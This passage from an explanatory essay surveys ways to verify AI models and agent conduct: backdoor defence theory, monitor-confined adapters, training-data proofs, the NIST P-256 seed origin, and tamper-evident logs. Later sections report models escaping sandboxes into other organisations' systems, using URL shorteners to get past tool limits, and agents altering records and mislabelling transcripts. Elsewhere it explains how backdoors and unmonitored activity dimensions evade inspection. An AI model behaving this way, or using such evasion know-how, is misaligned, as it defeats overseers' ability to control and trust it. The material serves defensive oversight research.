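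The proofs are hard to extend because they need an exact description of an honest model. A formula provides this for a layer of random numbers, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula. The paper's construction applies to pre-trained image classifiers and works only against inspectors with limited computing power.

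*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a result that favours the overseer when an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. The model must learn a rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so an overseer with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the overseer fails, but the attack also fails because the model can't learn the rule either.

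Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was large enough. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the overseer's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under another rule, which mixed all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both the attacked models and the overseer's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

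But the overseer needs examples of the trigger, and someone trying to show that no backdoor exists has none. Kaneko tried to obtain them with a tool that searches a model for likely triggers. For triggers made of several phrases that must appear together, this worked with up to eight phrases, though it usually took more examples, and it mostly failed with ten. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, so it is more useful against outsiders who slip bad examples into the training data than against a dishonest developer, who controls everything.

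### A game between an attacker and a defender

An overseer who can't clear a whole model might still be able to check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, studied this easier task at the Alignment Research Center. They describe it as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function from some class, and says how likely each input is.
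2. Chance picks an input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but may differ from the honest function on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the honest function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can study the function in full and has to say which it is.

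The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had an oddity and "backdoor" it by removing the oddity. The defender could not tell which version was the original.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least 1 − 15*dε*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, and equals the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination of yes and no. If *d* is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. Rare triggers help the defender, although they are the hardest for a tester to find.

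The defender wins by learning how the function normally behaves. It runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and uses the new function to predict the answer for the input in question. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs on which the backdoored function misbehaves. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and reports a backdoor if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

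Defending against a hidden backdoor takes exponentially long in general. It can be done efficiently for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but many classes are too rich for that. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss on the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every network. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce this kind of obfuscation, but much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

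A defender can sometimes do better by looking at how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Each extra question halves the share of random inputs that get that far, so a leaf 17 questions down receives about one input in 131,000. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a defender can flag every input that passes through 17 or more different questions. This rule flags at most 1% of ordinary inputs and catches at least 99% of random triggers if the backdoored tree differs from the honest one on fewer than one input in 10 billion. The check takes no longer than running the tree once. It assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and nobody has an equivalent for large neural networks.

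The researchers became interested in backdoors because a backdoored model resembles one that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since no random draw decides when the second kind of model misbehaves.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who only wants to use a model safely may not need to know whether it has a backdoor, just as people wash their hands without first looking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and credit it to Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper.

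Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and somebody has rigged it to give a wrong answer for 27 + 58. The user can avoid asking for that sum directly by picking a random number from 0 to 99, say 40. The user asks for 27 + 40, which is 67, then for 58 − 40, which is 18, and then for 67 + 18, which is 85. Only two of the 100 possible random numbers, 0 and 58, would have led to the rigged question. If the user does this three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is about 0.1%, though the user never finds out whether the program was rigged.

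This works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The paper proves similar guarantees when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function that depends on a few simple combinations of the inputs. In the linear case, the user picks two random points on a line through the input, asks the model about them, and extrapolates from its answers. The user repeats this and takes the median.

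The method loses precision because extrapolation magnifies errors. With *n* input numbers, the basic method needs a model that is 20*n* times more precise on most inputs than the answers the method guarantees. Suppose a credit score really were a linear function of 100 facts about the applicant, with applicants spread evenly over the possible range. To guarantee every applicant a score within 10 points of the clean one, the bank would need a model that was normally accurate to 0.005 points. The guarantee would then hold even for an applicant who had bought the secret change. The number of questions doesn't grow with *n*, and the bank needs no new training data, whereas training its own linear model would take at least about *n* examples.

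No structure of this kind is known for language. The 2022 paper also analysed a more widely applicable method, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. This protects against changes that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. The attacker can also rig all the answers near a chosen input. The linear method avoids this problem because it draws its questions from the whole range of inputs.

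### Limiting the influence of a few examples

Developers can also train a model so that a few bad examples can't plant a backdoor. One way is to split the training data into 100 parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 70 models vote for one answer and 30 for another, an attacker needs to change 20 votes to force a tie, so 19 or fewer additions or removals can't alter the result. The drawback is that each model learns from only a hundredth of the data.

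Differential privacy is another way to limit the influence of an example that an attacker has planted. It is a set of techniques for training on personal data so that the result barely depends on any one person's data. The developer limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input that later triggers the backdoor. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows how to combine a guarantee about training with one about noise added to inputs. The combined guarantee certifies that the model's answer to a particular input would stay the same even if an attacker had changed up to *R* training examples and moved the input by up to a distance *ρ*. The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10,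 two standard collections of small images, so how much computation the method would need for a large language model is unknown.

The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who controls more than *R* examples or uses a more conspicuous trigger. It also assumes that the developer followed the procedure. A bank that distrusts the developer would need evidence of how the model was trained, which the finished weights alone don't provide.

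### Confining an add-on to what a monitor can see

Companies often customize a public language model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that somebody else may have trained. They might run a monitor that checks the model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Most monitors read only part of that activity, so a malicious adapter could respond to a signal in the rest. One monitor of GPT-2, an early language model, could not read 640 of the 768 dimensions of activity. Honest adapters use those dimensions too, so activity there does not show that an adapter is malicious.

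*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) proposes building the adapter so that it can't read anything the monitor can't. If *x* is the model's internal activity, the monitor reads *Mx*, where *M* is a public table of numbers, and the adapter reads *Ax*, where *A* is a table the publisher keeps secret. The publisher must show that *A* = *CM* for some table *C*. The adapter's reading is then *CMx*, which can be computed from the monitor's reading, so a signal that doesn't change *Mx* can't change what the adapter reads.

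The publisher proves this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the buyer that the equation holds without revealing *A* or *C*. In tests, producing a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. On a model with half a billion weights, adapters built this way kept 98% to 99% of their usefulness. The buyer can therefore verify an exact negative claim about a secret object without trusting the publisher.

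But the claim is narrower than "this adapter has no backdoor", because an adapter could still react to a trigger that the monitor detects but doesn't flag as dangerous. The original model can also read the parts of its own activity that the monitor misses. Dahlem and Vieira calculate how much it can read and reduce that amount by widening the monitor, but the proof covers only what the adapter adds. The proof also doesn't help if somebody takes over the server and loads a different adapter. The buyer still has to decide whether the monitor covers the right things.

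## The view that a traceable origin can clear an object

An overseer who can't tell what a finished object contains may still be able to find out how it was made. If anyone can reproduce the object exactly by following the same recipe with the same harmless ingredients, the maker had little room to tamper with it. The overseer then has to check the recipe and ingredients, and work out how many other recipes and ingredients the maker could have chosen.

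Cryptographers often rely on this argument when a design needs an arbitrary number. A designer who gives no reason for a number might have picked it because it creates a secret weakness, so careful designers use something familiar, such as the digits of π. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) points out that this still leaves the designer some freedom, depending on which justifications the public will accept. If people would accept any of ten famous constants, ten ways of scrambling the digits and ten ways of writing them down, the designer can choose among 1,000 numbers, each with an innocent explanation.

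### The curves from the NSA

The best recent example concerns P-256, an elliptic curve that many websites use to prove their identity with digital signatures. Its equation is *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, modulo a large prime *p*. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in 2000 with four others of the same form. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that nearly all values of *b* should be secure, as far as anyone knows, but that somebody could in principle engineer a weak one.

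To rule this out, the standard derives *b* from a published 160-bit number called the seed. A hash function scrambles the seed so thoroughly that nobody can start from a weak *b* and work back to a seed for it. But a designer could try many seeds and keep one that gave a weak curve. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which didn't explain them, and the agency had put a backdoor in another NIST standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for the seeds, recalled hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, but couldn't remember the wording. Other people have guessed at the wording without reproducing the seeds.

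Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that there was no joke. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how Claude found the real source. Claude guessed that the seeds came from one of the simple random-number generators supplied with programming tools in the 1990s. Some of the NSA's seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times. One version of drand48, a standard Unix generator, always leaves that bit at zero.

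This generator multiplies its current state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 48 bits. Anyone who knows the state can run the steps backwards. The seeds of the five NIST curves reveal only part of each state, so Claude recovered the rest with lattice reduction, a standard method for such problems. It then stepped back to the starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock.

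Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, gives the recipe, which for P-256 runs as follows:

1. Start the generator with 871696354, the number of seconds from the beginning of 1970 to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Draw 20 bytes and treat them as a candidate seed.
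3. Hash the candidate, derive *b* from the result, and check whether the curve meets the standard's requirements.
4. If it fails, draw the next 20 bytes and try again.

The 1,842nd candidate is the published seed. A seed made in some other way would be very unlikely to fit this recipe. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or about 2^26. Even with 8,000 candidates for each second, the recipe can produce only about 2^39 of the 2^160 possible seeds, so an unrelated seed has about a 1 in 2^121 chance of matching one of them.

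### How much freedom the NSA had left

A clock reading is an innocent ingredient only if nobody shopped around for it. Suppose the NSA knew of a weakness that affects one curve in 2^*k*. It would need about 2^*k* attempts to find a weak curve, and *N* attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2^−*k*)^*N*

Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could have claimed any second in 1997 or 1998 and used any of the first 16 suitable curves after it. That makes *N* about 2^26 × 2^4 = 2^30, or "barely 30 bits of freedom". If the clock reading was genuine, *N* was 2, because only two of the first 1,842 candidates for P-256 gave a suitable curve.

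| Share of curves with the weakness | Chance of finding one if the NSA could choose the second | Chance if the clock reading was honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand (2^10) | almost certain | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million (2^20) | almost certain | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion (2^30) | 63% | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a trillion (2^40) | 0.1% | 1 in 500 billion |

The middle column shows that the recipe alone can't exclude a weakness as common as one in a billion. To exclude one, Valsorda relies on an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who consider it implausible that such a weakness could have escaped decades of public research. The recipe does exclude a more elaborate attack that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, because that attack needed 70 bits of freedom.

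The calculation also assumes that the NSA didn't try different recipes to get the result it wanted. If it had 1,000 equally ordinary recipes to choose from, *N* would rise to about 2^40, which is still a billion times too small for the Bernstein–Lange attack. An agency that never meant to publish its recipe also had little reason to look for a respectable one.

The NSA skipped several candidates that would have produced suitable curves, including candidate 876 for P-256, three for P-224, and seven more in the runs that produced curves for a related banking standard. Valsorda looked for a rule that would explain these choices and found none. He suggests that a bug may have rejected good curves about half the time. Anthropic argues that the NSA skipped too few candidates for deliberate selection of weak curves to be plausible, as the right-hand column shows for P-256.

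According to Owen, the origin of most of the curves' base points, the fixed points from which users calculate their public keys, is also still unknown. The origin of one seed in a separate family, the binary curves, is unknown too. Four other binary-curve seeds decode to February 1984, which is too early, but doubling the clock value gives 17 April 1998. The program may have halved the clock value. An investigator who allows such adjustments has to count them as extra freedom to fit the data, though one doubling adds only about one bit.

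### Compilers that reinfect themselves

The program behind the seeds was simple enough for Valsorda to rewrite, but most software is too large for that. Even an overseer who has read all of a program's source code has to trust the compiler that turned it into a binary, the file that computers run.

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained why this trust could be misplaced. An attacker can alter a compiler's binary so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a login program. The altered binary can also recognise the compiler's source code and put the alteration back into each new version. The source code of both programs is then clean, but recompiling the compiler doesn't remove the alteration, because the altered binary does the recompiling.

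*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a test for this attack that uses a second compiler, T, to check the suspect compiler, A.

1. Compile A's source code with A itself. The result should be identical to A's binary. This shows that the process is repeatable, but an infected compiler would pass as well.
2. Compile A's source code with T. The result should behave as an honest A would, although its bytes will usually differ from A's because T translates code in its own way.
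3. Use the result to compile A's source code again. The output should now match an honest A bit for bit.
4. Compare this output with the suspect binary. If they are identical, A's source code accurately describes A.

T can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. An attacker would have to infect both compilers in compatible ways to defeat the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has infected A and, independently, a 1% chance that T would hide the infection. A match then lowers the chance that A is infected to about 0.1%. Other people can repeat the test with other compilers, which helps as long as the compilers don't share an origin.

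The test shows only that the binary matches the source. If someone has written a backdoor into the source, the test will reproduce it.

Reproducible builds extend the comparison to ordinary software. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Once programmers have removed accidental differences, such as the date that many tools write into their output, strangers can each build the program and compare short fingerprints of their files. This would have helped in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which intruders changed the company's software while its servers were building it. Customers received a signed product with a backdoor that was absent from the stored source code.

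A traceable origin clears an object only if the materials it was made from are also harmless. In 2024 a programmer found a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. Whoever planted it had hidden most of it in files that looked like damaged test data. A volunteer who built xz from the published package would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

### Retracing a model's training

A developer could try to clear a model in the same way, by publishing the training data and code and letting somebody else repeat the training. But repeating the training of a large model costs about as much as training it the first time, and the result would not match the original bit for bit because of rounding differences between runs.

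*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less compute, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights routinely saved during training. The verifier can then retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the resulting weights are close to the reported ones.

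Retraining every segment would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier retrains only a few and uses a lighter test on the rest. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage gradually fades. If the developer claims that certain documents came between checkpoints 7 and 8, the model's predictions on them should improve sharply at checkpoint 8. In experiments on GPT-2, testing 1% of the documents was enough to expose checkpoints that the researchers had faked by averaging two real ones. The lighter tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

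The developer must also be unable to invent an innocent history afterwards. Choi and colleagues therefore derive the starting weights and the order of the documents from a seed, which the developer computes by hashing the entire dataset together with a 32-bit number of its choice. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed and reshuffles all the documents. If the developer later replaced an embarrassing document in the records, the saved checkpoints would no longer match the new order.

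The scheme is weakest against small secret additions to the training data. The verifier can't test the model's memory of documents it doesn't know about, so it has to retrain a segment that contains them. Suppose the verifier retrains ten of 1,000 segments at random. If the developer added undisclosed data to 300 segments, the verifier has a 97% chance of retraining at least one of them, but if the developer added it to only one, the chance is 1%. A large addition makes the weights move unusually far, so the verifier knows where to look, but a small one may not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect planted backdoors, which may need only a little data or a slight edit to the weights.

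Later work has reduced the rounding problem. In 2024 Dan Boneh and colleagues at Stanford University got identical training results on three types of graphics processor. They calculated with extra precision, rounded the results, and kept a log of the close cases so that a second machine could round them the same way. When a verifier can repeat training exactly, it no longer has to accept small differences that a developer could use to hide something, but it still needs the computing power for whatever it repeats.

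### Random numbers that the developer didn't choose

Tracing the origin of a model's random numbers could stop a backdoor that inspection can't detect. Bogdanov and colleagues described a statistical backdoor of this kind in 2026. Planting it differs from honest training only in how the developer generates the first layer's random weights.

The developer first picks the secret pattern, a list of +1s and −1s, and then draws weights that make it almost cancel out. If the weights came from a public source instead, such as a lottery draw held after the developer had committed to a design, the developer would have to start with the weights and then find a pattern that almost cancels out.

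The developer could choose a pattern in advance and hope that it suits the public weights. Suppose a layer turns 100 numbers into 10, and the pattern must cancel to within a thousandth of the usual size in all ten outputs. The chance of this is about 1 in 1,250 for each output and less than 1 in 10^30 for all ten. The developer could instead wait for the weights and then search for a pattern that fits them, but the security proof already assumes that no efficient method can do this. Under that assumption, publicly fixed weights would block the backdoor.

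They would not remove the patterns, which also exist in honest networks of this kind. The overseer would learn only that the developer almost certainly doesn't know any of them. A faster search method could let anyone use the patterns.

The check is easy for these networks because training never changes the first layer, so anyone can regenerate it from the public numbers and compare. In an ordinary language model, training changes all the weights, so the overseer would need a verified record of the training as well, and the developer could still plant a backdoor through the data. The seed in the scheme by Choi and colleagues isn't fully public either, because the developer can get as many new seeds as it likes by making trivial changes to the dataset.

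### Proving that a record was not used

People also want to know that a developer did not train on something, such as their medical file or their novel. Under European privacy law, they can withdraw permission to use their personal data, and the developer may then have to show that the current model doesn't depend on that data.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model's weights can't prove whether a record was used in training, because a developer can sometimes reach the same weights with or without it. Training adjusts the weights by the average effect of a small batch of records. Suppose records A, B, C and D would raise one weight by 1, 2, 4 and 5 units. A batch of A and D raises it by their average, 3, and so does a batch of B and C. A developer who trained on A and D can write B and C in the log,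 and anyone who repeats the step will get the same weight.

A real model has far too many weights to match this easily, but a forged log only has to come close enough for the difference to pass as rounding error. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) tested how often this works. For each training step that used the disputed record, a program drew many batches without it and picked the one with the most similar effect. This produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. Because the same model could have come from training with or without the record, such a log is enough to cast doubt on an accusation that the developer used it, but is poor evidence that the developer didn't.

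Forging a log to hide the use of a record fails when the record is an outlier, because no combination of ordinary records has a similar effect. A log that omits a record is therefore better evidence that the record wasn't used if it is a very unusual medical file than if it is a typical photograph of a cat.

Choi and colleagues say that their seed rules out these forgeries. A forger has to choose the replacement batches freely, but the seed determines every batch, and deleting the record from the dataset changes the seed. This protection works only if the developer adopted the scheme before training. The scheme also remains vulnerable to small additions, such as a single record. A developer could declare a dataset without the novel, follow the prescribed order, and secretly add the novel to one batch.

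A verifier could exclude that only by repeating every step, preferably with exact arithmetic. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a public trust that licenses data and wants to verify that a developer used nothing else. It notes that checking every checkpoint amounts to reproducing the training, and that developers may be unwilling to reveal their checkpoints for commercial reasons. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can support only the claim that it ran a particular procedure, under conditions that let outsiders check it.

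Even a perfect check of that kind covers only the file itself. If another document in the dataset quotes the novel at length, the developer can truthfully say it never used the novel, but the model may still be able to recite it.

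## The view that a complete record can clear a system's conduct

An overseer can examine a model directly, but can check an agent's past actions only through records. Suppose an island has one bridge, with a camera that photographs every number plate. If a car's plate is missing from the week's photographs, the car did not drive to the island that week, and nobody has to search the island. Supporters of complete records want engineers to build AI systems the same way. If every action goes through one recorded point, an action missing from the record did not happen.

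The argument assumes that every route by which the system can act passes the recording point, that the recorder drops nothing, and that nobody can change the record later without an overseer noticing. Each of these three premises needs its own support, and the well-known cryptographic methods support only the last. Somebody must also read the record and recognise any bad actions in it. If each premise independently holds for 99% of bad actions, the record contains about 97% of them, and a reader who recognises nine in ten of those will find about 87% of all bad actions.

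### A single door

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, the computer security specialist James P. Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. He required that programs be unable to tamper with the monitor, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Engineers call the second requirement complete mediation. The size limit matters because an overseer has little reason to believe that a monitor spread through millions of lines of code meets the other two conditions.

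To keep a complete record of an AI agent's actions, an engineer can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only connection leads to a small program called a proxy. The proxy holds the passwords, so the agent can send an email or change a database only through the proxy. The proxy should log each action before carrying it out. If it crashes in between, the log will list an action that never took place, but this does less damage to a claim that the agent did not do something than a missing entry would.

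Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly asks outside companies that test its models' cyber abilities to use a sandbox whose only outside connection, by default, is to the model's own API, and to store the access keys elsewhere. It asks testers to check this setup before every evaluation, and to have the model itself try to break out under close supervision. A failed escape is another search that found nothing, so its value as evidence depends on how good the model is at escaping.

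Anthropic issued this advice after finding that some of its models had reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be sealed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. OpenAI disclosed a case that was harder to prevent, in which models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability.

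A log can also record an action in a form that disguises it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that some Claude models used URL shorteners, which replace a web address with a short alias, to get around limits in their page-fetching tool. If a log contained only the aliases, an overseer who searched it for the real address would find nothing.

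### Making changes visible

The usual way to protect a record from later changes is to store a short fingerprint of each entry, made with a hash function. The fingerprint of a changed entry is different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*h*₁ = H(entry 1)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)

*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

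If somebody changes entry 5 in a log of 1,000 entries, every fingerprint from *h*₅ to *h*₁₀₀₀ changes. An overseer who kept a copy of *h*₁₀₀₀ can recompute the chain and see that the last fingerprint no longer matches.

That outside copy protects the log. A log keeper who holds the only copy can change entry 5 and recompute everything after it, or cut off the last 100 entries and leave a valid chain of 900. If the proxy sends its latest fingerprint to an outsider every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most about the last minute unnoticed. The agent should also have no way to write to the log. Case studies of misaligned agents on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include one agent that altered records and another that mislabelled a transcript.

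Checking one old entry in a chain can mean recomputing most of it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much cheaper. With eight entries, A to H, it works as follows:

1. Hash each entry.
2. Hash the results in pairs, to get one fingerprint each for AB, CD, EF and GH.
3. Hash those in pairs, to get fingerprints for ABCD and EFGH.
4. Hash these two together. The result is the *root*, which covers the whole log.

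To prove that C is in the log, the keeper supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of C and the fingerprints of D, AB and EFGH. The overseer hashes C, combines the result with D, then with AB and then with EFGH, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Each extra level adds one fingerprint to the proof and doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 fingerprints (2^20 is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

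### Proving that an entry is absent

If the keeper sorts the entries, the same tree can prove that an entry is absent. Suppose a log lists everyone an agent contacted last month, in alphabetical order, and the overseer asks about a company called Mercury. The keeper shows that entry 417,202 is Mercia and entry 417,203 is Meridian, with an inclusion proof for each. The left and right turns on the way to the root give each entry's position, so the overseer can check that the two are adjacent. Mercury would have to come between them, so it is not in the log. Together, the two proofs take at most about 40 fingerprints, or 1,280 bytes, and the overseer never sees the other 999,998 entries.

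This proof works only if the keeper sorted the whole list correctly. A dishonest keeper could put Mercury at position 900,000 and still produce the same two neighbours. An auditor can rule this out by checking the order of the full list once. Alternatively, the keeper can give every possible name a fixed place in an enormous, almost empty tree, and then prove that Mercury is absent by showing that its place is empty. The proof stays short because the fingerprints of empty branches are known in advance.

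Both methods show only that a name is absent. If the agent reached Mercury through an intermediary, the log would list the intermediary instead of Mercury. Sorting by the fingerprints of the files sent has a similar weakness, because encrypting stolen weights before sending them would change the fingerprint.

### Two versions of one log

A log's root changes whenever entries are added, so an overseer needs to know that the new log still contains the old one. Suppose a log has entries A to D on Monday and A to H on Tuesday. Tuesday's root is the hash of two fingerprints, one for ABCD and one for EFGH, and the first of these is Monday's root. The keeper supplies the fingerprint of EFGH, and the overseer combines it with the root saved on Monday. If the result is Tuesday's root, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of other sizes need a few more fingerprints, but a consistency proof for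 a million entries still needs only about 20. New entries in a sorted log don't all go at the end, so the keeper usually needs one tree in order of time and another in alphabetical order, and an auditor has to check that they contain the same entries.

Public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity rely on both inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets a client fetch a matching pair in one request.

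These proofs don't prevent a keeper from maintaining two logs. The keeper could show the regulator a log with the embarrassing entry removed, show the customer the full one, and give each of them valid consistency proofs. They would discover the trick only by comparing roots. Outside witnesses can do this for everyone by signing each root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If a root needs signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

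IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) goes further, proposing to make the log part of the certificate. The issuer logs everything it issues, and other parties check the log, add their signatures and can keep copies. A certificate consists of these signatures and an inclusion proof, so an unlogged certificate isn't valid. AI developers could borrow the idea. If a bank carried out an agent's payment only when it came with proof of a log entry, an unlogged payment would fail, even if the agent bypassed the proxy. This depends on the bank's cooperation, and most websites would accept an agent's request without that proof.

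### Entries that nobody wrote

A Merkle tree can't reveal an action that never reached the log. The simplest check for dropped entries is to number the actions at their source. If the log contains 5,001 and 5,003 but not 5,002, an entry is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal a loss at the end of the sequence, so engineers also have the source send a regular "still running" message.

A broken control can go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that the company had not noticed. That classifier filtered misuse and did not log actions, but a logger can also fail without anyone noticing. Engineers can measure this risk by performing a harmless test action every hour and checking that it appears in the log. If all 720 test actions in a 30-day month appear, the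 rule of three gives a loss rate below about 0.4% for actions like these, with 95% confidence.

Neither numbers nor test actions help if the agent can bypass the logger. The overseer then needs a meter that someone else runs, much as an accountant checks a company's cash book against the bank's statement. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, the log records 40 terabytes of outgoing traffic in a month, and a separate counter on the network cable records 40.3. The missing 0.3 terabytes may just be repeated packets, and could not hold a full copy of the weights unless a thief compressed them to less than a third of their size. In a data centre that sends 4,000 terabytes a month, the same percentage discrepancy would be 30 terabytes, enough for thirty copies.

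Computing time can be reconciled in the same way. A cluster of 1,000 chips provides 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the job records account for 99% of them, 7,200 chip-hours are unaccounted for, enough for ten chips to run an unrecorded job all month.

Reconciliation works best when the expected traffic is zero. In Anthropic's supposedly sealed tests, a counter on the outside connection would have exposed the misconfiguration as soon as one byte crossed it. Reconciliation is weakest against small secrets such as passwords, which fit into a few bytes. It also can't detect data hidden inside replies that the log already counts. An overseer can limit such hidden data only by recomputing the replies.

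The organisation a system contacts may also have records. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 incident report on three events in which agents probed Epoch AI's website during another company's alignment evaluation. A website's server log doesn't depend on the tester's equipment, so it is useful to compare with the tester's records. But an overseer can't ask every website for its logs.

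### Checking which program keeps the log

An overseer may approve the proxy's code and still not know whether the developer runs it. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that contains a secret signing key from its manufacturer.

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it. The chip combines each result with the last in a hash chain, so a later program can't erase an earlier one.
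2. The overseer sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the random number together with the final fingerprint of the chain.
4. The overseer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that the approved software should produce.

The random number stops the developer from replaying an old answer. The chip can also withhold the key for signing log entries unless the fingerprint is right, so a modified logger could not produce valid entries.

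Attestation assumes that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody can extract the chip's key. That assumption is weaker when the developer keeps the machine in its own building. The 2025 attack TEE.fail recovered attestation keys by reading the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The fingerprint also describes the software only as it was at startup, so it doesn't change if an intruder later exploits a bug in the approved program. Even a perfect attestation covers only one machine, so an overseer still needs the network counter in case there is an unlisted machine in the next room.

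### Comparing before and after

An overseer can check for side effects by looking at the results as well as the actions. Engineers take a complete snapshot of a system before the task and another afterwards, then list every difference. Storing the files' fingerprints in a Merkle tree makes the comparison quick. Nothing has changed if the roots of the two trees match, and engineers can find one changed file in a million by following the mismatch down 20 levels, which takes about 40 comparisons.

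Some of the differences would have appeared without the agent, because computers constantly update clocks, caches and logs. Engineers can estimate which ones by running an identical copy of the system for the same period with no agent. Suppose 412 files changed with the agent and 405 of them also changed in the copy. If the task called for five of the remaining seven changes, somebody has to investigate the other two.

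It isn't safe to ignore the 405 files that change anyway, because an agent could add a line to one of them. Engineers therefore have to compare the contents of each file as well as the list of names. Where the contents vary at random, they need several idle copies to learn what variation is normal. A proof that uses the frame rule would avoid this problem, but only for programs that somebody can specify and verify.

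Snapshots and logs have different gaps:

| What the agent did | Snapshot comparison | Log of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file through the proxy | Detects it | Detects it |
| Changed a file through an unrecorded path | Detects it | Misses it |
| Created a file and deleted it again | Misses it | Detects it |
| Read a secret | Usually misses it | Detects it |
| Sent a message to an outsider | Usually misses it | Detects the message but not its effect |

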